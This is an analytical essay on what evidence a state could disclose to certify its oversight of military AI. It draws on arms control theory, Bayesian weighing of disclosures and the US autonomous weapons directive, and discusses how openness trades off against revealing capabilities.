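# Evidence a state could disclose to certify its oversight of military AI without revealing capabilities

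## What a state would certify and what it needs to keep secret

Military AI is artificial intelligence that a country's armed forces develop, operate or use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adopts a similar definition. Military AI includes software that sorts satellite images, schedules aircraft maintenance or proposes targets to an officer, as well as the guidance systems of some missiles and drones. Lethal autonomous weapons are one part of this category. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes them as systems in which humans delegate lethal decisions to machines.

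Armed forces that field such systems also have rules for them, at least on paper. Lawyers review a new weapon before it enters service, engineers test it, commanders supervise its use, and investigators look into accidents. These rules and practices make up the state's oversight of its military AI, and the systems they apply to are its covered systems.

Governments usually see very little of how other states oversee their military AI, and this harms both sides. CNAS warns that a country may rush poorly tested systems into service because it fears that a rival will do so first. A state that can show its testing is real gives its rivals less reason to rush. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2024) also notes that when a government blames an accident on a malfunction, it is easier to believe if it had disclosed the weakness beforehand.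 To reassure other governments, a state can issue a certification, which is a formal statement, with evidence, that its oversight meets a stated standard. The receiving state, meaning the foreign government or agency that gets the statement, then has to decide how much of it to believe.

### Certification in place of inspection

In arms control, states have often settled such doubts by sending inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the precedent of a clause that lets each party request an on-site inspection of any facility on another party's territory. Military AI is poorly suited to this kind of inspection. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, expects armed forces to audit these systems internally and thinks an extensive external audit is unlikely to be possible.

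Inspection has also become rarer across arms control. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how compliance is checked. Under some, an independent body has access; under others, states report on themselves or just consult each other; nearly 40% have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which had kept the American and Russian nuclear arsenals under formal monitoring, expired in February 2026. A certification is a form of self-reporting, which Wan and colleagues compare to checking one's own homework. The evidence a state attaches is meant to make the certification more credible without letting inspectors in.

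Diplomacy on autonomous weapons leaves much of the checking to national governments too. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts working under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus on elements of a possible future instrument. These include human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a system's life, and responsibility and accountability, according to the group's chair in the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia welcomed the report at the same meeting and said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that each state conducts the legal reviews under its own obligations. Under the US-led Political Declaration of 2023, which 54 states had endorsed when Marijan wrote,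 a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit its military AI. Even if all of this becomes binding, outsiders will have to look at a state's internal procedures to know whether it complies.

What a state can put in the package depends on who will read it. An ally may need to know whether its troops can work safely beside the system, and a state can tell it more, although Shoker and colleagues note that even allies sometimes withhold information about how a capability works. A rival has the most reason to doubt the statement and to search it for secrets. An international agency could in principle read more than it passes on. The International Atomic Energy Agency works this way. Its safeguards agreements oblige it to take "every precaution" to protect confidential information it learns in its work.

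### Facts about oversight and facts about capability

Oversight facts concern the institution, including who approves a system, what kinds of tests it must pass, who can order it to stop and who investigates when something goes wrong. Capability facts concern the weapon, including its range and accuracy, the conditions in which it fails, the targets it looks for, where its data come from and how many such weapons exist.

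A state can often easily separate facts about its oversight from facts about its capabilities. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran. Wan and colleagues cite a press investigation that found outdated data was the likely cause, because the Pentagon's AI-driven targeting platform still classified the site as a military compound. To show how it oversees such a platform, a state could disclose whether a rule limits the age of target data and which officer must enforce it. It could do so without revealing capabilities, such as which satellites and databases supply the platform.

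Testing is harder to split in this way. Suppose a state fields an aerial drone with a camera and a model that recognises military vehicles. Saying only that it tested the drone before fielding it would be weak evidence of care, because any state would say the same. The state therefore adds that the trials covered night, rain, snow, smoke, camouflage netting and inflatable decoys. This is much better evidence, because whoever wrote the list had evidently thought about how image recognition fails. But the list omits dust and desert, which gives a rival a fair idea of where to fight the drone. If the state also publishes the scores, the rival learns which kind of netting works best against it.

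That worry is reasonable because a system's good performance in one setting may not carry over to another. Marijan gives the example of a reconnaissance system that performs well in Ukraine and is then sent to a desert, where its earlier tests provide little evidence of its reliability. She also quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who points out that adversaries have incentives to push a conflict towards situations the AI wasn't trained for.

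The power to stop a system raises the same difficulty. The claim that an operator can recall a drone at any time holds only while the radio link works, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may have to act where communications fail. If the state explains what the drone does when it loses the link, it shows that it has planned for loss of control, but a rival would also learn what jamming would achieve.

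| What the state discloses about the drone | What this suggests about oversight | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| An office outside the programme had to approve it | Someone was in a position to refuse | Almost nothing |
| It passed trials in weather, concealment and deception | Testers considered the usual ways of failing | Little |
| The full list of trial conditions | Testers looked for specific failures | Conditions that nobody tried |
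| Scores for each condition | The state measured failures and set a limit | Which weather or camouflage works best |
| What it does when the radio link fails | Planners expected to lose control at times | What jamming would achieve |

Assurance is the confidence a disclosure should add, and secrecy cost is the help it gives a rival. Both mostly increase from the top of the table to the bottom.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

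The general form of this problem comes from Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They model two states, one of which could arm in secret while the other watches. In each period the watcher detects a secret effort with probability τ, which rises as the first state opens itself to monitoring. The first state keeps its promise not to arm if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is the gain from having the new weapons relative to the punishment for getting caught; λ is the chance that one period's effort succeeds; k is the cost of that effort; and δ discounts the future. The left side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is the surplus the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the cheater forfeits its share either when the weapons appear or when the watcher detects a failed attempt. If arming is quick or the prize is large,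 τ has to be high. The transparency requirement is the lowest value of τ that deters cheating.

However, openness can also expose secrets unrelated to compliance. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also sees how someone might attack it. Above a certain level of openness, called the security requirement, the monitoring state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by honouring the deal. A deal is possible only if the transparency requirement is below that level. If it is above, the two states go on arming even though both would be better off with an agreement. Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring didn't leak other secrets, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

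Their historical cases show why a refusal is hard to interpret. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. But Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, and its fear of the inspectors was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The risk of such infiltration is also the standing objection to giving secrets to an international agency. Britain resisted inspection between the wars because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France to find out. A state that receives a certification with information withheld should therefore consider that the omission may hide sham oversight, a real strength or an embarrassing weakness.

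The same history includes a success, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. During the talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself, and the treaty relied on narrower ones. Fujimoto and Benz explain that the banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Experts built a detector that distinguished the two by their neutron emissions while revealing little else about them.

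Coe and Vaynman write about limits on arms, and a certification of oversight imposes no limits, so the temptation to cheat is different. A state that fakes its testing saves time and money but does not gain a secret arsenal. Their model implies that less transparency should be needed to deter cheating when the gain from it is smaller. This is the best theoretical reason to think that documents could partly replace inspectors. It is weaker in a crisis because, as CNAS points out, the pressure to cut testing short has historically been highest just before and during wars. The smaller gain also does not increase how much a state can safely disclose, because a rival that learns the drone has had no desert trials can use that fact equally well whatever the purpose of the disclosure.

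### Why software makes the trade-off sharper

Unlike an inspector who examines a missile, someone who obtains a trained model's files has the capability itself. They can test camouflage patterns against the model in private until one works. This is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes protection of models, data and code against theft a condition for the verification methods it considers.

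Software also changes after inspection. Much of *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) covers ways to detect whether someone has altered a system's code since it was inspected. Marijan notes that even ordinary updates, made honestly, can alter a system's behaviour in ways that are not immediately apparent, so a test of one version of the drone may be weak evidence of how the next will behave.

Military AI is also hard to observe from outside. In the 1920s, the British Admiralty could expect to hear about a new battleship from some source. With AI, only data centres and chips leave a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Mittelsteadt adds that an observer cannot easily tell whether a human or an algorithm controls a function.

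*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of what a state does. When the uses look alike, monitoring has to be intrusive, and when the technology is deeply integrated, intrusive monitoring exposes unrelated secrets. Technologies with both problems, such as cyber weapons, have almost never come under an arms control agreement. Vaynman and Volpe expect the same of AI and predict that states will balk at disclosing algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that monitors see less unrelated activity. This helps with civilian AI but does little for a drone, which is itself the sensitive military object.

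### Two starting positions

Fujimoto and Benz, who are sceptics, write that current AI commitments rely on self-verification, whereas military systems need rigorous checks by several parties. Nuclear inspectors can measure neutrons, but no comparable method shows whether an advanced model will make a catastrophic decision. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biological weapons, for which decades of negotiation have produced no formal verification regime. Wan and colleagues predict that if military AI also ends up without such a regime, every state will give itself top marks. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026), on AI-enabled weapons in Africa, likewise argues that rules cannot reliably protect people when nobody can check compliance. A strict sceptic would therefore give almost no weight to a certification without access.

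CNAS proposes that states publish how they test military AI while withholding technical details, much as the United States promotes strict legal reviews of weapons without releasing the reviews. Shoker and colleagues would also share some results of evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, because these can show what a model does with less risk of revealing how its makers built it. Mittelsteadt would apply the same separation within a single drone. Inspectors could examine its weapon-release system and trace the command to fire back to a human, while the operating system and other secret software stayed closed.

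The two camps are partly answering different questions. Fujimoto and Benz want to know what a model will do in a crisis, and a description of a review board cannot show that. A state that certifies its oversight claims only that particular people examined the system and had the power to reject it. That claim concerns offices, staff and decisions, which are easier to describe safely than a model's weaknesses. CNAS's chief worry about publishing test procedures is that rivals would learn from them and field more reliable weapons.

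The American precedent shows that a state can describe its oversight while revealing almost nothing secret. Its weakness as evidence is that a government whose review office had never rejected a weapon could publish the same description.

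## How to weigh a disclosure

The receiving state has to judge how hard a disclosure would be to produce if the oversight were a sham. It also has to work out which claims the disclosure supports, because "our oversight works" combines several claims, and some are much harder to show than others.

### Five claims

1. Rules exist. The state has written down which systems need review, who reviews them and what standard they must meet. A sham looks like a statement of principles that names no office, sets no deadline and leaves "military AI" undefined.
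2. A named body applies the rules to every covered system. A sham can have a real office with real staff who review only uncontroversial software. The important weapons bypass them through an exemption, a narrow definition or another agency's authority.
3. That body can refuse a system, and sometimes does. In a sham, the record contains only approvals, the reviewers answer to the head of the programme under review, or the review starts after the ministry has signed the production contract. A record of approvals is not conclusive, since developers who expect a strict review may fix or drop bad systems before they submit them.
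4. The state tested its systems to the standard. A sham looks like the sentence "the system passed all required tests", with no word on who set the pass mark, when they set it or which version they tested.
5. The rules hold in use. Operators follow them in combat, commanders don't quietly waive them, and someone investigates failures. A sham looks like years of operations without one acknowledged waiver, incident or correction, even though journalists have reported accidents.

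Each claim is harder to prove than the one before because it depends on more events, and on events further from the ministry's files. A directive is one document, while its use in the field involves thousands of decisions, many of them secret. Testing raises further problems, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists three for a state that wants to trust an evaluation of another country's model: whether it was the right model, whether the process was secure for both sides, and whether the tests were effective. Even an honest state can run ineffective tests.

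Unlike the other claims, the claim about coverage applies to every weapon, so a single unreviewed weapon disproves it, however many examples of reviewed weapons the state discloses, and those examples can't prove it. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter from a handbook for intelligence analysts, recommends looking for evidence that contradicts a hypothesis, because anyone can make a long list of facts that fit it.

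### The likelihood ratio

The same chapter compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. Evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the chance of seeing the evidence if oversight is real by the chance of seeing it if oversight is a sham.

Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes trials of the method at the CIA. The formula is

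R = P × L

where P is the odds before the new evidence, L is the likelihood ratio and R is the odds afterwards. A confidence of 50% means odds of 1. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one.

Suppose the receiving state is 50% confident that the other state's oversight is real. (The percentages in these examples are invented to show the method.) The other state then publishes a directive on military AI. Perhaps 95% of states with real oversight would have one, but so would 80% of states with sham oversight, because a directive takes little effort to write. The ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so the receiving state's confidence rises only to 54%.

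Suppose an official watchdog publishes a report that criticises the review office and documents the corrections that followed. Perhaps 60% of states with sound oversight would release such a report, compared with 10% of states with sham oversight. The report is then six times as likely under sound oversight, so it raises confidence that the oversight is sound from 50% to 86%.

Defenders of the method argued that analysts disagree with or without numbers, and that stating figures makes the disagreement visible. They were answering critics who had told Zlotnick's colleagues that analysts would never agree on exact figures. Analysts can also easily check how much a disputed figure matters. If only 5% of states with sham oversight would release the watchdog report, its release raises confidence that the oversight is real to 92%; if 20% would, confidence rises to 75%. In both cases, the report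 is much stronger evidence than the directive.

The figure for sham states deserves most of the analyst's attention. To estimate it, the analyst can ask how many people would have to lie, how many others would have to keep quiet, and how much embarrassment the government accepted by publishing. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* suggests rating each item by how easily someone could fake it. It also warns against ruling out deception just because there is no sign of it, since a well-planned deception leaves few signs.

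A single document can have different ratios for different claims. A state whose review office is strict but never sees a handful of secret programmes might release critical watchdog reports almost as often as a fully sound state, say 50% of the time against 60%. Such a report then has a ratio of 1.2 as evidence that the office covers every system, which is no better than the directive. It is still good evidence that the office can reject a system. I expect readers will often mistake it for evidence of full coverage too, because a frank report makes all of the state's oversight look honest.

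Prior opinions can also affect the ratio. Zlotnick describes an analyst in 1962 who thought Moscow would never be so foolish as to ship missiles to Cuba, and therefore doubted refugees who reported seeing them. Similarly, a rival government that starts out suspicious may dismiss a genuine watchdog report as staged. It then counts its suspicion twice, once in the starting odds and again in the ratio.

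Some disclosures change oversight as well as reflecting it. If a legislature gives the review office a legal veto, the office may become stricter because of the new law. For such evidence, Zlotnick suggests starting from imagined even odds, estimating what the odds would be after the news, and using those odds as the ratio. Multiplying the ratios of several documents also requires the documents to be independent of one another.

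### When silence is evidence

The method works for missing documents too. Suppose the receiving state expected a watchdog report and none appeared. If 40% of states with sound oversight and 90% of states with sham oversight would withhold it, the ratio is 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44, and the receiving state's confidence that the oversight is sound falls from 50% to 31%.

| What the receiving state sees | Chance if real | Chance if sham | Ratio | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
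|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive published | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% | 54% | 83% |
| No directive | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| Critical watchdog report published | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| No watchdog report | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 10% | 31% | 64% |

A published directive is only weak evidence of sound oversight. But almost every state with sound oversight would have published one, so the lack of a directive counts heavily against a state, more than the lack of a watchdog report does.

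Silence can lead others to assume the worst. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it but cannot lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller discloses the true number.

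*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman does best by disclosing everything. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains why economists call this unravelling. The firm with the best news discloses it, so silence shows that a firm's news is not the best. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose, and so on.

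The argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing. If that held for military AI, every state with decent oversight would open its records, and only states with sham oversight would stay silent. In slides on a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Verrecchia, Zhu points out that when disclosure has a cost, outsiders cannot tell whether silence hides bad news or good news that was not worth the cost of releasing.

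That model assumes disclosure does a state the same harm whether the results are good or bad. The problem is worse for weapons tests, because thorough testers find more weaknesses and so have more to hide. If 95% of states with sound oversight and 98% of those with sham oversight would withhold detailed test scores, withholding them lowers an observer's confidence that a state's oversight is sound from 50% to 49%. A state that won't say whether its review office has ever refused a system has much less of an excuse, since a rival would learn almost nothing about any weapon from the answer.

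The argument also requires statements that someone can check. Grossman contrasts a doctor who says which medical school they attended and how many malpractice suits they have faced with one who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our oversight is robust" is like the second doctor's claim. The blog post's full title suggests another limit, which is that the audience's preferences may be uncertain. A government may not know, for example, whether a long list of refused weapons would reassure its rivals or mainly alarm its own voters.

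People are often too trusting when information is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Governments get little such feedback, because years may pass before anyone learns whether a certification was true. A sensible precaution, before a disclosure arrives, is to list the expected documents and estimate how often states with sound oversight and states with sham oversight would withhold each one.

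### Completeness and currency

Milgrom's result depends on the buyer being able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also studies a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Likewise, a state that receives three of twenty audit reports, chosen by the other government, should assume that the remaining seventeen are no better than the worst of the three. An honest state therefore has good reason to let an auditor choose the sample.

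A complete disclosure includes totals, because a statement that the board refused two systems is hard to interpret on its own. If the state reports that the board reviewed 31 of the 35 covered systems, refused two and exempted four on grounds of secrecy, readers can check those figures against later reports and against any weapon that appears on a battlefield. Numbering the board's decisions consecutively also helps, because a missing number shows that the state has left one out.

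Evidence also goes out of date. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was defensive. Zlotnick observes that even an analyst who believed these assurances should not have treated them as permanent, because governments change their minds. Evidence about military AI may also go out of date because the system itself changes.

An analyst should re-estimate the likelihood ratio when a document is old. Suppose the watchdog report is two years old and a new minister has since replaced the review board. The analyst then has to estimate what share of states whose oversight is a sham today would have had such a report two years ago. If that share is 30% rather than 10%, the ratio falls from 6 to 2, and the report raises confidence from 50% to only 67%. A certification should therefore give the date of each piece of evidence, the software version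 it concerns and any major changes since.

### Provers and verifiers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows two terms from computer security. A Prover tries to show, perhaps falsely, that it follows the rules, and a Verifier, which may be a government body or a third party, checks. The certifying state's role is similar to the Prover's, and the receiving state's is similar to the Verifier's, but the receiving state has far fewer tools. The paper's Verifier can run confidential tests on models, attach monitoring devices to chips and interview staff, while the receiving state mostly reads what the other government chose to send.

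The proposal distinguishes a false declaration from a truthful declaration of something that breaks the rules, made in the hope that nobody notices. The second risk matters a good deal for documents, because a government might state deep in an annex that its review board only gives advice, and count on readers to miss it.

A cheating Prover will choose the point where detection is least likely, so the scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Confidence in the five claims is limited in the same way. If the receiving state is 95% sure of four of them but only 40% sure that the review body covers every system, its confidence in all five together cannot exceed 40%, however much more evidence it gets about the other four.

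In nuclear non-proliferation, a Verifier can presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is violating the rules. That presumption is fair when the state has accepted a duty to submit to checks. A state that volunteers a certification has usually accepted no such duty, so the receiving state should estimate how much its silence counts as evidence, as with the missing watchdog report.

### A scale for secrecy cost

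The certifying state has to weigh the assurance a disclosure gives against what it reveals. The answers to three questions give a rough score from 0 to 6.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a rival learn? | Only who decides, and by what rules | General facts about the system or its tests | A weakness, limit or plan it can exploit |
| How long does it stay useful? | Weeks | Until the next major update | For the system's service life |
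| Can the state withdraw it? | Yes, quickly and cheaply | Only with delay or expense | No |

If the first answer is 0, the total is 0, because a useless fact does no harm however long a rival keeps it. The first question covers only what is new to the rival, so confirming a fact that its satellites or spies have already supplied does the state little harm.

A state can rarely withdraw a disclosure by getting the document back. It can stop showing a paper to visitors in a reading room, but it cannot recall one it has published. Sometimes it can change the thing the paper describes. If test scores reveal that a certain camouflage netting fools a drone, the state can retrain the model and update the fleet. Disclosing the scores would get 2 points for the weakness, 1 for lasting until the update and 1 for the expense, a total of 4. If the drone's behaviour under jamming depends on hardware that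 the state cannot replace, describing that behaviour would score 6.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers two comparisons that help answer the first question. It treats the location of data centres as less sensitive than the models inside them, because a competitor can use a stolen model directly. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The paper also notes that a test whose only output is "pass" or "fail" gives the other side very little information. Disclosing only that the drone passed would therefore reveal much less than disclosing its scores, but it would be weak evidence unless the receiving state also knew who set the pass mark and how many systems had failed.

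## Publishing the rules: directives, principles and toolkits

The text of its own rules is the easiest thing for a government to include in the package, because it usually exists already and describes offices and duties more than weapons. It may be a directive, which orders named officials to do particular things, or a statement of principles, which lists values. Some governments also publish toolkits, the checklists and forms that staff use to apply the principles.

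The United States provides the fullest public example of such rules. In 2012 it became the first country to publish a policy on autonomous weapons in such detail, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The latest public edition is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

### What Directive 3000.09 contains

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only the targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Many autonomous weapons need an extra approval by top Pentagon officials, called senior review, but purely semi-autonomous ones do not.

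A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a general class, such as one model of tank, does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) applies this definition to a drone swarm sent against a formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives, and the definition does not settle whether the drones may then search for them one by one.

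The word "intended" leaves another gap. Armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they are capable of full autonomy, and only doctrine and policy limit them to that role. Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. The directive forbids commanders to exceed such limits without the required approval, but a foreign government could not tell from examining a captured Altius whether commanders had obeyed.

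All weapons under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate".

Testing must show that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The glossary lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. These duties apply to every procurement route, including rushed purchases. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system if it starts to behave in unintended ways after it enters service.

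After the first operational trials, developers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. If an update adds a new operating state, testers study how the weapon behaves in it, and a change in how the weapon moves between operating states may require a fresh trial of the whole system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets these rules as covering changes that come from machine learning. However, much of this duty applies "as directed by" the Pentagon's director of operational testing, so how much testing is required depends partly on what that official orders.

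The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes every system that is not a weapon. This is probably the most important exclusion for military AI, because software that proposes targets to an officer is arguably not a weapon. The targeting platform that still classified the Minab school as a military compound may therefore fall outside the best-known American rules on autonomy.

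Two proposals aim to close this gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's bill that would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole sequence of finding, choosing and striking a target as one weapon system. Until a state makes a similar change, if it relies on a weapons directive for its certification, it should also name its separate rules for targeting software or admit that it has none.

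The directive also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or restrict research, prototyping or experiments, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive.

### Duties and slogans

A published text is good evidence for the first of the five claims, that rules exist. It helps with the other four only to the extent that it gives outsiders something to check. Some sentences in Directive 3000.09 do this and others don't, because it repeats the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI alongside its own instructions.

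| Duty in the directive | What an outsider could ask for | What would suggest a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Nothing definite | Nothing definite |
| Certify that operators have had training on the system | The number and dates of certificates | Operators who report having had no training |
| Test changes made after the first operational trials | Dates of updates and of the tests that followed | An update in the field with no test on record |
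| Break off or consult an operator if the attack cannot stay within its limits | Confirmation that trials covered this case | Wreckage far outside the intended area |

A government with sham oversight could copy the last three duties immediately, since specific rules are as easy to write as vague ones. But a government that expects to break its rules has a reason to keep them vague, because each specific duty gives it another way to be caught. Specific wording therefore makes a directive slightly better evidence of real oversight when it is published, and much better evidence if auditors and journalists then spend several years looking for breaches and find few.

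In the United States, publishing a directive has revealed little about how it is applied. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon stayed quiet when reporters asked, for months after the 2023 revision, how it was carrying out the new reviews. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as disclosing little about how it applies the directive. Officials have also acknowledged that the department's AI projects do not always follow its AI guidelines closely, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), which covers a congressional watchdog's report on the guidelines.

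Publishing the directive reveals almost nothing that needs to stay secret. A rival learns who decides and by what rules, which scores 0 on the scale in the previous section. It also learns that American weapons should break off or consult an operator in some circumstances, but the directive covers so many weapons that this helps little against any one of them. CNAS worried about rivals copying published test procedures, but Horowitz counts imitation as a benefit and describes the directive as a model for countries that are writing their own policies.

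### The "human in the loop"

People often describe military AI by a human's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. With a human on the loop, a person watches the weapon and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

In June 2026, a Pentagon official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the department uses autonomous capabilities, citing Directive 3000.09 (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

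The directive's text does not support this. Three months earlier, the Congressional Research Service explained that the directive requires human judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control. It also said that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and it equated the directive's category of autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop". Horowitz says that the drafters deliberately left the words "human in the loop" out of the directive.

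The official spoke of a human operator, and the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon. That wording fits poorly with a more generous reading. Horowitz points out that "human in the loop" can refer to a whole operation, in which some commander always authorises the use of force. If switching on a weapon is enough to put its operator in the loop, then practically every weapon has a human in the loop, including those that the Congressional Research Service puts in the opposite category.

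The official may also have been describing current practice, which can be stricter than the rules, as with the Altius. Such practice would be reassuring, but the directive is not evidence of it. Officials have also been inconsistent. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying he did not think it was still possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

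The US government has adopted a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. Horowitz quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using them. Directive 3000.09 has no such requirement, and the contrast suggests that the omission is deliberate.

A receiving state should therefore check every official summary against the text. A false summary suggests that the person who signed the certification may not know the rules well, but it does not show that oversight is a sham. Horowitz notes that senior leaders occasionally make statements that do not match official policy, and thinks this can be inevitable in such a large organisation. The certifying state can avoid the problem by quoting the text with paragraph numbers, and by separating claims about what the rules require from claims about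 what its forces currently do.

### The case for vague wording

American officials have openly defended the vagueness of "appropriate". A 2016 statement by the US Mission to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, called the wording deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. A 2018 government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, adds that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

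A single fixed level of human control would probably be too strict for some weapons or too loose for others, and Horowitz gives persuasive examples. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun, has defended American ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but switches it to automatic when missiles arrive faster than a person can handle. A rule that someone must approve every shot would defeat the gun's purpose. Horowitz also imagines an air-to-air missile that uses an AI model to look for its target after launch. Nobody could recall it, but pilots already fire radar-guided missiles under similar conditions. An autonomous tank would meet a much greater variety of situations, so it would need closer supervision.

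This is also why the United States has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners against autonomous weapons prefer. Horowitz says the phrase implies more human supervision than many precision-guided weapons already in service have.

Secrecy provides another argument, since a public promise that a certain drone never attacks without an operator's confirmation would invite jamming.

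Critics reply that vague terms cause problems of their own. Human Rights Watch complained that the 2023 revision left key terms ambiguous. Just Security argues that unclear definitions can mislead officers on the battlefield as well as the public, and that governments that define the same words differently will struggle to agree on common rules. The more basic problem is that if "appropriate" covers both approving each shot and launching a missile that nobody can recall, it is hard to imagine a weapon that would clearly fail the standard, so a receiving state would learn very little from a promise to meet it.

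The arguments for flexibility justify a vague standard but not a vague procedure. A state can keep the word "appropriate" and still publish who sets the level of judgment for each weapon, what they must consider and where they record the decision. Just Security lists some factors they could consider, such as the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. The state can also publish worked examples that use old or imaginary weapons, which would show how officials interpret the standard without revealing anything about a weapon in service. The directive already uses examples on a small scale, illustrating a specific target group with a flight of aircraft or a flotilla of ships.

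### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Previously, the Pentagon had to revisit it only every ten years, as with all its directives.

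NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on the same subject, along with the associated guidance. It orders agencies to prepare standard testing methods, and a classified annex was due within 90 days.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December 2026, no updated directive could be found, nor any news report that the Pentagon had issued one. The department may be late, or it may have issued the new text without publishing it. The 2023 edition is therefore the latest public text but not necessarily the one in force. Congress may know more, because the defence secretary must by law notify its defence committees of any change.

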